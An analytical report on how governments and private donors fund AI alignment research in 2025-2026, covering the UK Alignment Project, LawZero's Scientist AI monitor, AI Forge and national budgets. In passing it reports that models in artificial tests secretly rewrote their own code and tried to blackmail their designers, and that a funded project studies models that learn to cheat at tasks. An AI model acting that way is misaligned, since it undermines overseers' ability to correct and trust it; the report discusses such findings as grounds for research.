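The Alignment Project works more like a shared application system than a single fund. Researchers apply once. According to *How to apply*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the funder or funders that support a project then sign an agreement with the researcher's institution, and funders other than AISI may set different terms.

This arrangement lets some backers pay for things that others can't easily support. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly, but 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. A professor who has to recruit a researcher first could do little in four months. British subsidy law also limits government grants to businesses, so a firm that had received more than £315,000 in such aid over three financial years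 might be ineligible. Private investors can still fund such a firm in return for a share of it, and the project offers companies this kind of venture capital.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its research sponsors, experts assigned to the proposals, judged the short first versions, and 101 applicants advanced. The sponsors then spent about three weeks helping these applicants improve their plans and budgets. An independent panel assessed the full proposals. The sponsors did not sit on the panel because AISI worried that they would argue for proposals they had worked on. A selection board made the final decisions.

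Only about one applicant in eight passed the first stage, but 60 of the 101 on the shortlist won funding, so the sponsors' early judgements mattered more than the panel's. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, whereas the NSF sends its applicants the full reviews.

Private backers could have more influence over the Alignment Project than Open Philanthropy had over SLES, where it had no vote, because each funder in the project may score proposals by its own criteria. It is unclear how many funders did so.

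The expert advisory board is another possible source of influence, because it guides the fund's research focus. One member, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the first 60 grants. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it is unclear whether any advisers helped choose projects.

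AISI's payment rules are also stricter than most private donors'. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A new nonprofit with no savings may therefore struggle to pay its staff in the first few months, while a university can easily wait.

### What the first round funded

If the 60 awards add up to £27 million, they average about £450,000 each. At that average, OpenAI's money would cover about 12 projects, and the whole £12 million that arrived in February would cover about 27. Without the February money, the first round might have been little more than half as big.

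Four awards went to Canadian researchers through CIFAR (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each provides C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, plus computing, with a possible second year. The first-year awards total C$660,000, so the rest of CIFAR's C$1 million would cover a second year for only two of the projects.

Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is studying failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of its conversations, the chance that a tester sees no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million conversations without a failure. Testing on that scale is expensive, and testers would have to repeat much of it whenever the developer changed the model. Jiang plans to use statistical methods designed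 for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models.

Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, studies models that go wrong after release. A model can learn to cheat at its tasks or drift from its purpose without the user noticing, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute to which he and Jiang belong. Kong will test whether continued training can reliably correct such a model while it is in use, or whether it needs more basic safeguards.

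The other two Canadian projects are at the University of Toronto. Zhijing Jin is using game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn wants to train models on simulated data from particle physics. Because researchers know exactly how the simulation produced the data, they can check whether a model has learned the true pattern. Kahn's project is the least directly connected to alignment, though better predictions of how models generalise would help the field.

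Other winners also come from outside computer science. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are economists who study how rules and information shape people's incentives. They will apply this work to AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget. According to Stanford's *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system.

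The Alignment Project is much closer to alignment research in the full sense than SLES was, because AISI asked for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI systems. In February the British government said a second round would open in the summer, but AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants and gives no reason for the change. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the fund opened, now runs Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times what the whole coalition raised.

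### LawZero

Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, launched LawZero with private money in June 2025. Press reports at the time put its initial funding at nearly $30 million, from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute.

Its main project is Scientist AI, a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate facts from opinions.

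In September 2026 LawZero announced C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. At the exchange rate in Canada's 2025 announcement, that is about £165 million, six times the size of the Alignment Project and more than Coefficient Giving is paying for Resolution.

BetaKit's report does not give each country's share, how many years the funding covers, or the split between grants, loans and computing. LawZero says it will use the money to hire researchers and secure computing, which suggests that it is mostly a grant. But governments sometimes count loans or access to public computers in their funding totals. LawZero would have to repay a loan and couldn't use donated computing to pay salaries, so the value of the C$300 million to LawZero depends on terms that are still unclear.

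Both governments' funding brings some benefit to their own country. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build up computing capacity in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". Consistent with the public-good argument, governments seem more willing to pay for safety research when part of the benefit stays in the country.

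LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressures. But governments supplied about 88% of the C$300 million and the reported launch money, which together come to about $250 million. Whether governments can influence the research will depend on the funding agreements.

The governments have also put far more money behind one idea than the Alignment Project put behind 60 projects. Building a large AI system takes more computing and staff than a £450,000 grant can buy, so a big award may be the only way to test Bengio's approach. If it fails, the loss will be much larger than from a failed Alignment Project grant.

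### The newer schemes

Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and other funders are offering $10 million for research on safety when many AI agents interact. Agents that behave well individually can still cause harm as a group. For example, trading programs that follow similar rules might all sell at once and crash a market. Of the three named funders, only ARIA is a government body. It isn't clear how the partners divide the cost or who chooses the projects.

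AI Forge is a planned forum for American universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, and the NSF announced it on 1 June 2026. The third partner is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI models. According to Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, the agencies would govern the forum jointly and a nonprofit would administer it. Griffin writes for a company that sells grant-application software, so his account is weaker evidence than an official document.

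The forum would fund research in three areas: understanding how AI systems reach their decisions, keeping them under human control, and defending them against attacks. Defense against attacks was outside the scope of SLES. Projects would receive between $750,000 and $3 million for up to a year, and the agencies would review their list of 15 research challenges every six months. Universities would share their results with other members, preferably as open source, which would help make the research a public good.

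Eligibility is less clear. The agencies asked universities about their AI expertise, computing resources, national security partnerships and record of putting research into use. A strong alignment group with no military connections might therefore be at a disadvantage.

When Griffin wrote on 13 June, the forum had not opened, and the agencies had not disclosed its budget or named the nonprofit. They were aiming to open it in the summer, but it is unclear whether they did. Griffin guessed that the forum might support 20 to 60 projects at a time, which would cost $15 million to $180 million a year at the expected grant sizes. The money will presumably be mostly federal. AI companies are supposed to take part, but Griffin doesn't say whether they will pay.

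Nvidia's pledge to Britain includes no public money. The company values one year of the promised computing at $50 million, which is more than the whole Alignment Project is worth. Computing probably costs Nvidia less to provide than customers would pay for it, so the gift may cost the company much less than the stated $250 million. Someone else will have to pay researchers' salaries. It isn't clear who will decide which projects get the computing.

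### Whose money came first

LawZero is the clearest example of governments funding a project after private donors. Donors paid for the launch, and about 15 months later two governments contributed several times as much.

The Alignment Project mostly went the other way, with government leading and private funders following. AISI, a public body, created it and ran the selection. Private partners took part from the start, but OpenAI's £5.6 million came only after AISI had vetted the proposals. Nvidia also offered computing power to a country that was already funding AI safety research. AI Forge began with federal agencies, though private donors had funded much of the earlier work on controlling AI systems.

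The table includes SLES, which received its public and private money together. The public share for LawZero counts only the launch money and the C$300 million.

| Scheme | Size | Public share | Who controls selection | Whose money came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | $20 million, or $25 million if the gift was extra | 75% to 80% | The NSF | Both together |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | At most 79% | AISI's selection board, though funders may add their own scoring | Public |
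| LawZero | Nearly $30 million, then C$300 million | About 88% | Governments and donors chose LawZero, which runs its own research | Private |
| Many-agent call | $10 million | Unclear | Unclear | Public and private together |
| AI Forge | Undisclosed in June 2026 | Probably most or all | DARPA and the NSF, with CAISI | Public |
| Nvidia's pledge | Computing valued at $250 million over five years | None | Unclear | Public |

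## How much do governments spend on their own account?

Britain's AISI had a budget of £66 million for the year to March 2026. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had at most $10 million for the year to September 2026. Both exist mainly to test AI models, so neither figure measures spending on alignment research.

The table lists public money that has both a date and an amount. Some rows overlap. For example, CAISI's $10 million may be part of the $55 million below it.

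| Public body or programme | Period | Amount | Main purpose | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Year to March 2026 | £66 million | Testing, research and grants | Perhaps a quarter to a half |
| UK: AISI | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million a year | The same | Part, not itemised |
| UK: AISI, extra money | Announced October 2026 | £120 million, no period given | Testing, research and standards | Unclear |
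| UK: Safeguarded AI | From 2024 | £59 million | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems | Most |
| US: CAISI | Year to September 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing and standards | Little |
| US: AI research at the standards agency NIST | Year to September 2026 | At least $55 million | Measurement science | Little |
| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) | Awards in 2023 and 2024 | $20 million | University research | A minority |
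| Canada: AI Safety Institute | From 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing | Part, not itemised |
| Canada and Germany: LawZero | Announced September 2026 | C$300 million | A system to monitor AI agents | Most |
| EU: contracts for the AI Office | Offered in 2025 | About €9 million | Testing | Little |

### Britain

According to DSIT (2025), the science department that AISI belongs to, AISI's budget was £66 million for 2025/26 and is planned to total £240 million over the following four years. The planned budget from April 2026 therefore averages £60 million a year, 9% less than in 2025/26 before inflation. DSIT says the money will "maintain current operations" and warns that all its figures are a guide. Mint reported both figures but described the £240 million as money AISI got in 2025.

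In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money. AISI's budget will rise to £100 million a year if the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, or to £90 million if it also covers the current year.

The same package included £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in computer systems. Together these sums are almost two and a half times AISI's extra money. They pay for protection against germs and hackers, often with the help of AI, and none of them is for alignment research.

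In its own work, the AI Security Institute (AISI) develops and tests ways to reduce risks, and some of this is alignment research. It also does other kinds of research. In one recent study it measured the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and AISI reported that two of them performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Another study examined how chatbots persuade people. Governments can use such results to prepare for new threats, but the studies don't make a model more likely to do what its developer intends.

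AISI's alignment spending in 2025/26 was very roughly £15 million to £35 million, under several assumptions. Governments supplied at most 79% (£21 million) of the £27 million Alignment Project. The estimate assumes that they supplied at least a third (£9 million), and that all of the public money came from AISI's 2025/26 budget. It also assumes that AISI's staff spent 10% to 30% of the rest of that budget on their own alignment research. Those two percentages are guesses, and they can't be checked against DSIT's single budget line.

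AISI's other grants are harder to classify. Its £5 million Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, on subjects including protecting critical systems from failure and preventing the misuse of AI, according to the UK government. A project on system failures might count as alignment research, but one on misuse would not.

ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, set aside £59 million in 2024 for its own alignment programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims to find mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. If ARIA spends the money evenly over four years, that is about £15 million a year. DSIT's table gives only ARIA's total budget, which will rise from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30.

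UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government. That is nearly seven times AISI's £240 million, but it covers AI of every kind. Some of it will probably reach safety researchers, though the total doesn't show how much will be spent on safety.

### The United States

Congress's spending agreement for 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. It then gives "up to" $10 million to work through CAISI, so the centre could have received less. NIST's other AI work consists largely of developing ways to measure AI systems, which helps alignment researchers only indirectly.

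CAISI has struggled to do even its main job. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned a few months later. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

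Now that publication has ended, CAISI's $10 million buys less of a public good than the same sum spent on open research. If it keeps a model's test results secret, the government may still benefit, but other developers and university researchers cannot use them.

The NSF made the last SLES awards in 2024. Spread over three to four years, the $20 million still gives researchers about $6 million a year. DARPA's AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical ways to predict what an AI system can do. That overlaps with alignment research, but DARPA's main concern is whether military systems will work. AI Forge had no published budget as of June 2026.

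The outlook for university grants is poor. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told a House committee that total federal science funding would fall in 2027. He also promised $5 billion to promote the use of AI in science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISSI's annual budget, but it will pay for scientists to use AI rather than for making AI safe.

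Lawmakers also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details. Under a proposed rule, political appointees instead of peer reviewers would choose which research proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios said the change was necessary because fewer proposals now pursue groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. If the rule takes effect, an alignment researcher's chances of federal funding could depend more on whether the administration likes the subject.

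### What Congress might add

An American agency usually gets money in two steps. Congress first authorises a programme, often with a maximum budget, and then appropriates the money in a separate law. The agency can spend only what Congress appropriates.

The biggest proposal for CAISI has so far passed only a House committee. The House Science Committee approved the bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, in June 2026. It would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in November, in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), that a summer bill he co-wrote, probably the same one, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. Republicans hoped the House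 would pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control. Even if the bill becomes law, the centre will receive that money only if Congress also appropriates it.

Congress has not settled the appropriations for 2027 either. In late November the Senate's top Democrat on defence spending said the two parties still had to agree on the overall totals, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft science bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November and would provide $8.8 billion for the NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. The summary in the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no amount for AI safety.

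The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, not counting local projects, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. CAISI would have to compete with the rest of NIST for a share. In the report accompanying the bill, the committee asks the NSF to do more to train workers in AI and encourages research on AI's effects on society, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Neither of these is alignment research.

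Other bills from autumn 2026 would set up testing and regulation. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The comparison mentions no grants for safety research.

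The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the reviews would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill was still before House committees in mid-November.

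The White House has also told developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The developers would presumably pay the auditors, who would check models rather than do research.

CAISI's best chance of new money may be a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends this route because a veto could shut down the government. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

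### Canada, the EU, Japan and China

In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI Safety Institute, which does research as well as testing. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany are giving LawZero equals 30 years of the institute's budget.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, mainly enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, so most of its running costs are better counted as supervision than as research. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with evaluating the risks of these models, including the risk that people lose control of them.

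The EU also pays for work on "trustworthy AI" through Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The term covers privacy, fairness and reliability as well as alignment. Counting all of these grants would greatly overstate spending on alignment research, so the totals below exclude them.

Spending in Japan and China is even harder to estimate. Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to a larger public agency, and several ministries share its work. China's counterpart is a network of existing universities and laboratories. Some of its members publish alignment research, but their general budgets also pay for work that makes AI more capable. Any figure for either country would be a guess. The totals exclude both, so they understate public spending worldwide.

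### Public and private money compared

The comparison uses an October 2026 exchange rate, when £120 million was worth $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Donors' giving is for 2025 and government budgets are for 2025/26, because government financial years start in April or October.

A cautious count of public money includes only the three national institutes and comes to $106 million: $89 million (£66 million) for AISI, $10 million for CAISI and about $7 million for one year of Canada's institute. A generous count adds $55 million for NIST's AI research, $20 million for Safeguarded AI, $6 million for SLES and $3 million for the EU contracts, for a total of $190 million.

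| What the comparison counts | Private donors | Governments | Private money as a multiple of public |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety funding, 2025 | $566 million | $106 million to $190 million | 3 to 5 |
| Technical safety, including testing, 2025 | $157 million to $314 million | $106 million to $190 million | 0.8 to 3 |
| Alignment research only, 2025 | $12 million to $314 million | $40 million to $75 million | Impossible to say |
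| All AI safety funding promised in 2026 | $1.6 billion | $480 million to $565 million | About 3 |

Donors clearly spent more than governments in 2025 on the widest definition, but their lead is less certain for technical work. The low end of the private range counts only Coefficient Giving's technical grants, while the high end adds everything the other funders gave, technical or not. The public figures in that row are too high because the national institutes do some policy work. Donors therefore probably spent more on technical safety as well, though perhaps not by much.

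The figures for private and public spending on alignment research are too vague to compare. The private range starts at Transformer's $12 million estimate for Open Philanthropy in the year to July 2025 and ends at the highest possible figure for all technical work. The public range is the AISI estimate plus Safeguarded AI and small amounts from Canada and SLES. If Coefficient Giving spent half of its technical money on alignment research, which is only an assumption, it alone gave about $79 million, slightly more than the top of the public range.

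The 2026 comparison counts promises, many of which cover several years. The private figure leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, whose money counts as industry funding. The extra £120 million for AISI and the C$300 million for LawZero make up two-thirds to four-fifths of the public total. Without them, donors would be promising about 9 to 16 times as much as governments. Public funding has grown quickly in 2026, but most of the growth comes from these two announcements, and neither government statements nor press reports give the number of years the money must last.

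In the United States, donors still spend more than the government. Even a generous count of government spending, which includes all of NIST's AI research, comes to $71 million a year. Coefficient Giving's technical grants alone would have exceeded that even if half the money had gone abroad.

In Britain, the government probably spent more than donors did in 2025. To match AISI's budget, donors would have had to give British groups $89 million, more than half of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety worldwide. The gap between British donors and taxpayers may have been smaller for alignment research alone.

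Government funding overtook private funding in Canada in 2026, unless Germany is paying almost all of the new public money for LawZero. LawZero had launched with nearly $30 million in private money, about four times the yearly budget of Canada's AI Safety Institute. Germany's share of the new money is undisclosed. If it is more than about 5%, the German government is spending more than the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, which expects to give about $10 million in 2026.

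## Does the donors' dominance show that governments spend too little?

The argument from the donors' dominance to public neglect has four steps:

1. Alignment research is a public good, so companies and governments tend to pay for too little of it.
2. A few private donors pay for most of the research done outside AI companies.
3. Governments would pay more if they weighed the benefits properly.
4. Alignment research is therefore underfunded.

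The first step holds for published research. The second was true of AI safety funding as a whole in 2025, though it is less certain for alignment research alone. The third step doesn't follow from the first two, because it depends on what another dollar of research would achieve, which nobody can work out from the donors' share.

Even the main donor, Coefficient Giving, doesn't cite its dominance as evidence that governments spend too little. In October 2025 it called efforts to reduce the risks from AI "profoundly underfunded", but it based this on the size of the risks and the comparison with climate. It used its own large share to make a separate point, that other donors could correct its blind spots.

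### Why the share is a poor guide

This table uses the earlier example of ten countries that would together do best to spend $200 million on alignment research. Donors pay 80% of the total in every row.

| Donors | Governments | Total | Value of the next dollar to everyone | Level of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | $20 million | $100 million | $2 | Too low |
| $160 million | $40 million | $200 million | $1 | Right |
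| $240 million | $60 million | $300 million | Nothing | Too high |

The donors' share of funding can also rise while a shortage shrinks. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants in 2025. If the field was short of money, the increase eased the shortage but also made the donors look more dominant.

A field may be neglected even when governments provide nearly all its money. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) puts private giving to nuclear security at about $47 million a year and US government spending at $63.4 billion, so donors pay less than a tenth of 1% of the total. Toma, who has worked for a network of funders in this field, still thinks it is highly neglected. Governments spend heavily on weapons, while donors pay for independent research and public education that can act as a check on governments.

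A large private share is evidence of underfunding only if it is more common in underfunded fields than in well-funded ones. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that alignment research is underfunded, and that donors dominate 80% of underfunded fields. If donors also dominate 20% of well-funded fields, learning that they dominate alignment research should raise her estimate from 50% to 80%. If they dominate half of well-funded fields, it should rise only to about 62%. The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates why the other possible explanations matter, since each is a reason donors might dominate even if governments were spending enough.

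### Do donors go first and governments follow?

Rob Reich, the Stanford political theorist who debated Berger about AI money, has a theory that would explain the donors' early lead. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he set out two benefits of foundations in a democracy. They can fund public goods that the government overlooks (his "pluralism" argument). They can also plan further ahead than companies or elected officials and take risks that neither would normally take (his "discovery" argument).

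Reich prefers the discovery argument, because ordinary people's charitable gifts can provide pluralism too. In *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, his Boston Review reply to critics, he considers whether public grants could provide discovery just as well. The NSF already offers such grants, but he thinks foundations are better protected from politics and that their experiments cost the public less because most of the money is private. His examples of political interference include a bill passed by the US Senate to end nearly all NSF funding for political science. The proposed rule that would let political appointees choose federal research grants raises a similar concern today.

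This argument only partly supports the AI donors. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, Reich defends foundations as a way to experiment with social policy, so applying his argument to technical research stretches it a little. He also says he doesn't know whether foundations take the risks that would justify their tax breaks.

If alignment research fits his theory, public spending on the lines of work that donors tried first should rise some years after the donors' spending, and donors should eventually be able to move on.

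Molecular biology roughly followed this path. In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity built on an oil fortune, hired Warren Weaver to run its natural sciences division. He paid researchers to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to living things, and in 1938 he coined the term "molecular biology". According to the historian Kohler's *The Management of Science*, a typical project received about $6,700 a year for three years, and Weaver had chosen 39 projects by the end of 1934.

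The programme ran from 1933 to 1951. The Rockefeller Archive Center credits the programme's rapid progress with drawing in governments and companies, which were funding the field on a larger scale by the 1950s. Weaver then planned the foundation's move into agricultural research. But *Science Spawned by Foundations*, from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, says that federal money displaced the foundation's against Weaver's wishes. It also notes that historians disagree about how much credit Weaver deserves.

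Foundations' share of American medical research funding fell sharply after the early 1900s. CSPO compares more than $1 million of Rockefeller spending in 1902 with the $50,000 that the federal government gave in 1904 to the laboratory that became the National Institutes of Health. The comparison is rough because it covers only one government laboratory and credits the 1902 spending to the Rockefeller Foundation, which was not founded until 1913. By 2007 foundations provided just over 4% of US biomedical research spending.

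The government's later spending on medical research suggests that the field was underfunded when donors dominated it, but the research had also become more valuable by then, partly because the early work had succeeded. That was hard to foresee. In 1934 David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and one of Weaver's supporters, saw no dependable evidence that large efforts would produce results quickly enough to justify great expense. Another of the foundation's trustees wanted to spend much of its money on studying crime.

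Alignment research fits the pattern fairly well outside the United States. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2015, and 11 years later Britain, Canada and Germany are paying for research. Donors paid for the early work on AI control and for LawZero's launch, and public money followed in both cases. The United States fits much less well, since the NSF's joint programme ended without a successor. Coefficient Giving is also giving more than ever, so the donors are not moving on.

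Even where the pattern fits, spending may still have been too low. If research is worth paying for today and governments wait ten years to fund it, it is underfunded for those ten years. Waiting makes sense only if governments can learn something first, such as whether the research can succeed.

In nuclear security, donors could not hand their work over to governments. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had supported the field for about four decades and was providing around $15 million of the $47 million a year. It ended the programme in 2023 after giving a final $30 million. MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that a review had found the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time, and does not claim that governments had taken over. Toma expected another private funder, Longview Philanthropy, to replace about $10 million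 a year of the lost funding.

The difference may be that governments wanted the results of molecular biology but have less reason to pay for independent criticism of their nuclear policy. Technical alignment research is more like molecular biology in this respect. Donors may have to keep paying for advocacy for stricter AI laws, which is more like criticism of nuclear policy, however much governments spend on technical research.

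### Do governments fund the same work under other names?

If governments pay for more alignment research than the accounts show, many publicly funded projects should meet the definition of alignment research without using the term. Accounts of research funding before the Second World War could have had a similar gap. According to Kohler, the US government and industry spent more on research than the foundations did, but they did the work themselves, so the foundations were still the main patrons of university science. Anyone who counted only grants to universities would have missed most of the research.

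Some public money for alignment research is probably hidden in this way. If UK Research and Innovation spent 5% of its AI budget on alignment research, that would be about £20 million a year, roughly what AISI probably spends on alignment. Nobody has published the real percentage.

However, few projects in the NSF's joint programme clearly dealt with systems that might become more capable than people, which is a reason not to count public spending too generously. Differences in labelling may therefore explain much of the gap between public and private spending on safety in general, but less of the gap on alignment in the full sense.

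### Were there enough researchers?

A field that has run out of good researchers should have money left over and few strong applications. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition showed signs of this. Open Philanthropy added only $1.2 million, a small fraction of what applicants had requested, so it evidently did not think most of the unfunded requests deserved money.

The shortage of researchers seems less severe now. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that progress in AI had greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. AISI's Alignment Project also received more than 800 applications. A lack of researchers is a reasonable explanation for low public spending ten years ago, but a weaker explanation for low spending today.

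In 1938 Weaver noticed that able young physicists were reluctant to move into biophysics because it offered no reasonable chance of a permanent job. The field needed professorships, laboratories and training, which the Rockefeller Foundation was unwilling to provide on the necessary scale. A government that finds too few alignment researchers has reason to make fewer project grants this year, but also to train more people and create secure jobs for them.

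### Do the donors simply worry more?

If the donors' unusual beliefs explained the difference in spending, we would expect governments to have rejected their concerns and funded other subjects. That was a fair description of 2016, when Karnofsky set out his case, but it is less accurate now that the Alignment Project and LawZero both use public money to work on the risks that worried him.

Concern about future people may also explain less of the donors' dominance than it seems to. Suppose that spending $1 billion on research would reduce the chance of an AI accident costing $10 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the research breaks even without counting any benefit to people not yet born. The expected benefit would be ten times the cost if the reduction were one in 1,000, but only a tenth of the cost if it were one in 100,000.

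People who care only about the living can therefore support a great deal of alignment research, or none, depending on how much they think it reduces the risk. There is little evidence on how much it does. Coefficient Giving cites a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, who estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold by 2028 if AI matched top virologists on certain tests. The survey shows that people other than donors worry about AI, but it concerns people's deliberate or careless use of AI and does not estimate how much alignment research would help.

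### Do companies already pay?

If this explanation is right, companies spend a lot on safety compared with outside funders, and others can use the results. The first part may well be true. At the high end of the rough estimates, the pay of the companies' safety staff alone would exceed everything donors gave to AI safety in 2025. Leaving companies out makes the donors look more important than they are.

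The second part is doubtful, because companies can keep their findings secret. American drug companies began spending heavily on research in the 1930s, but according to CSPO they mainly funded their own laboratories. The federal government still became the main funder of basic medical research after the Second World War. Large company budgets didn't remove the need for open research in medicine, and OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project suggests that at least one AI company sees a need for it in alignment.

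### The best case on each side

The strongest case that spending is too low doesn't depend on who pays. It starts from the public-good problem, which affects both governments and companies. Many more researchers are also available than a few years ago, and they have practical examples to study. Coefficient Giving reports that models have secretly rewritten their own code and tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. If AI is advancing quickly, research that arrives too late will be much less useful.

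Coefficient Giving is the main defender of this view. The participants in the NSF's 2025 workshop made a narrower case for government grants to academics. Both stand to gain if others accept the conclusion.

The case against more government spending is that funding is growing faster than anyone can spend it well. Donors and governments together promised roughly $2 billion in 2026, and only a few dozen people choose the private grants. Extra money might mostly raise the salaries of researchers who already work on alignment. On this view, developers should also pay to make their own products safe, which leaves less for taxpayers to fund.

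Different people hold different parts of this view. Favaloro, the former Open Philanthropy grantmaker, blamed slow technical grantmaking partly on a lack of excellent projects, and some people in the AI industry think safety fears are exaggerated. The economists Tyler Cowen and Christopher Coyne, replying to Reich in 2013, objected more generally to treating large private gifts as a problem. Coyne compared creating a foundation to buying a car, and Reich answered that nobody gets a tax break for buying a car. Cowen thought policy would be better if foundations had more influence over it. On the two economists' view, donors who pay for a public good are doing something useful, and the donors' dominance doesn't show that governments have failed.

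The first case is stronger for the years up to 2025, at least for open research on more capable systems, because funding was small and the number of researchers was rising. Choosing between the cases is harder for 2026, since much of the new money has not yet produced results.

### What would independent evidence look like?

The most direct evidence that governments spend too little would be high-quality proposals that nobody funded, provided that the judges neither gave nor received the money. A large number of applications is not enough. In nuclear security, a group of private funders held its first open call after MacArthur's exit and received nearly 500 applications. It chose 12, which will share $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The success rate of about 2.4% doesn't show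 whether the other proposals were nearly as good or mostly weak.

The Alignment Project's shortlist is a better test of whether governments spend too little. The project did not fund 41 shortlisted proposals, which would have cost about £18 million in total at the average award. If the outside panel scored many of them almost as highly as the winners, the fund was too small for the good work proposed. AISI could publish the scores without naming the applicants.

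It could also follow both groups for a few years. Some rejected researchers will find money elsewhere, and it could compare their results with those of the lowest-scoring winners. Similar results would suggest that AISI had set its cutoff too high. But rejected researchers who find other funders are probably better than those who don't, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

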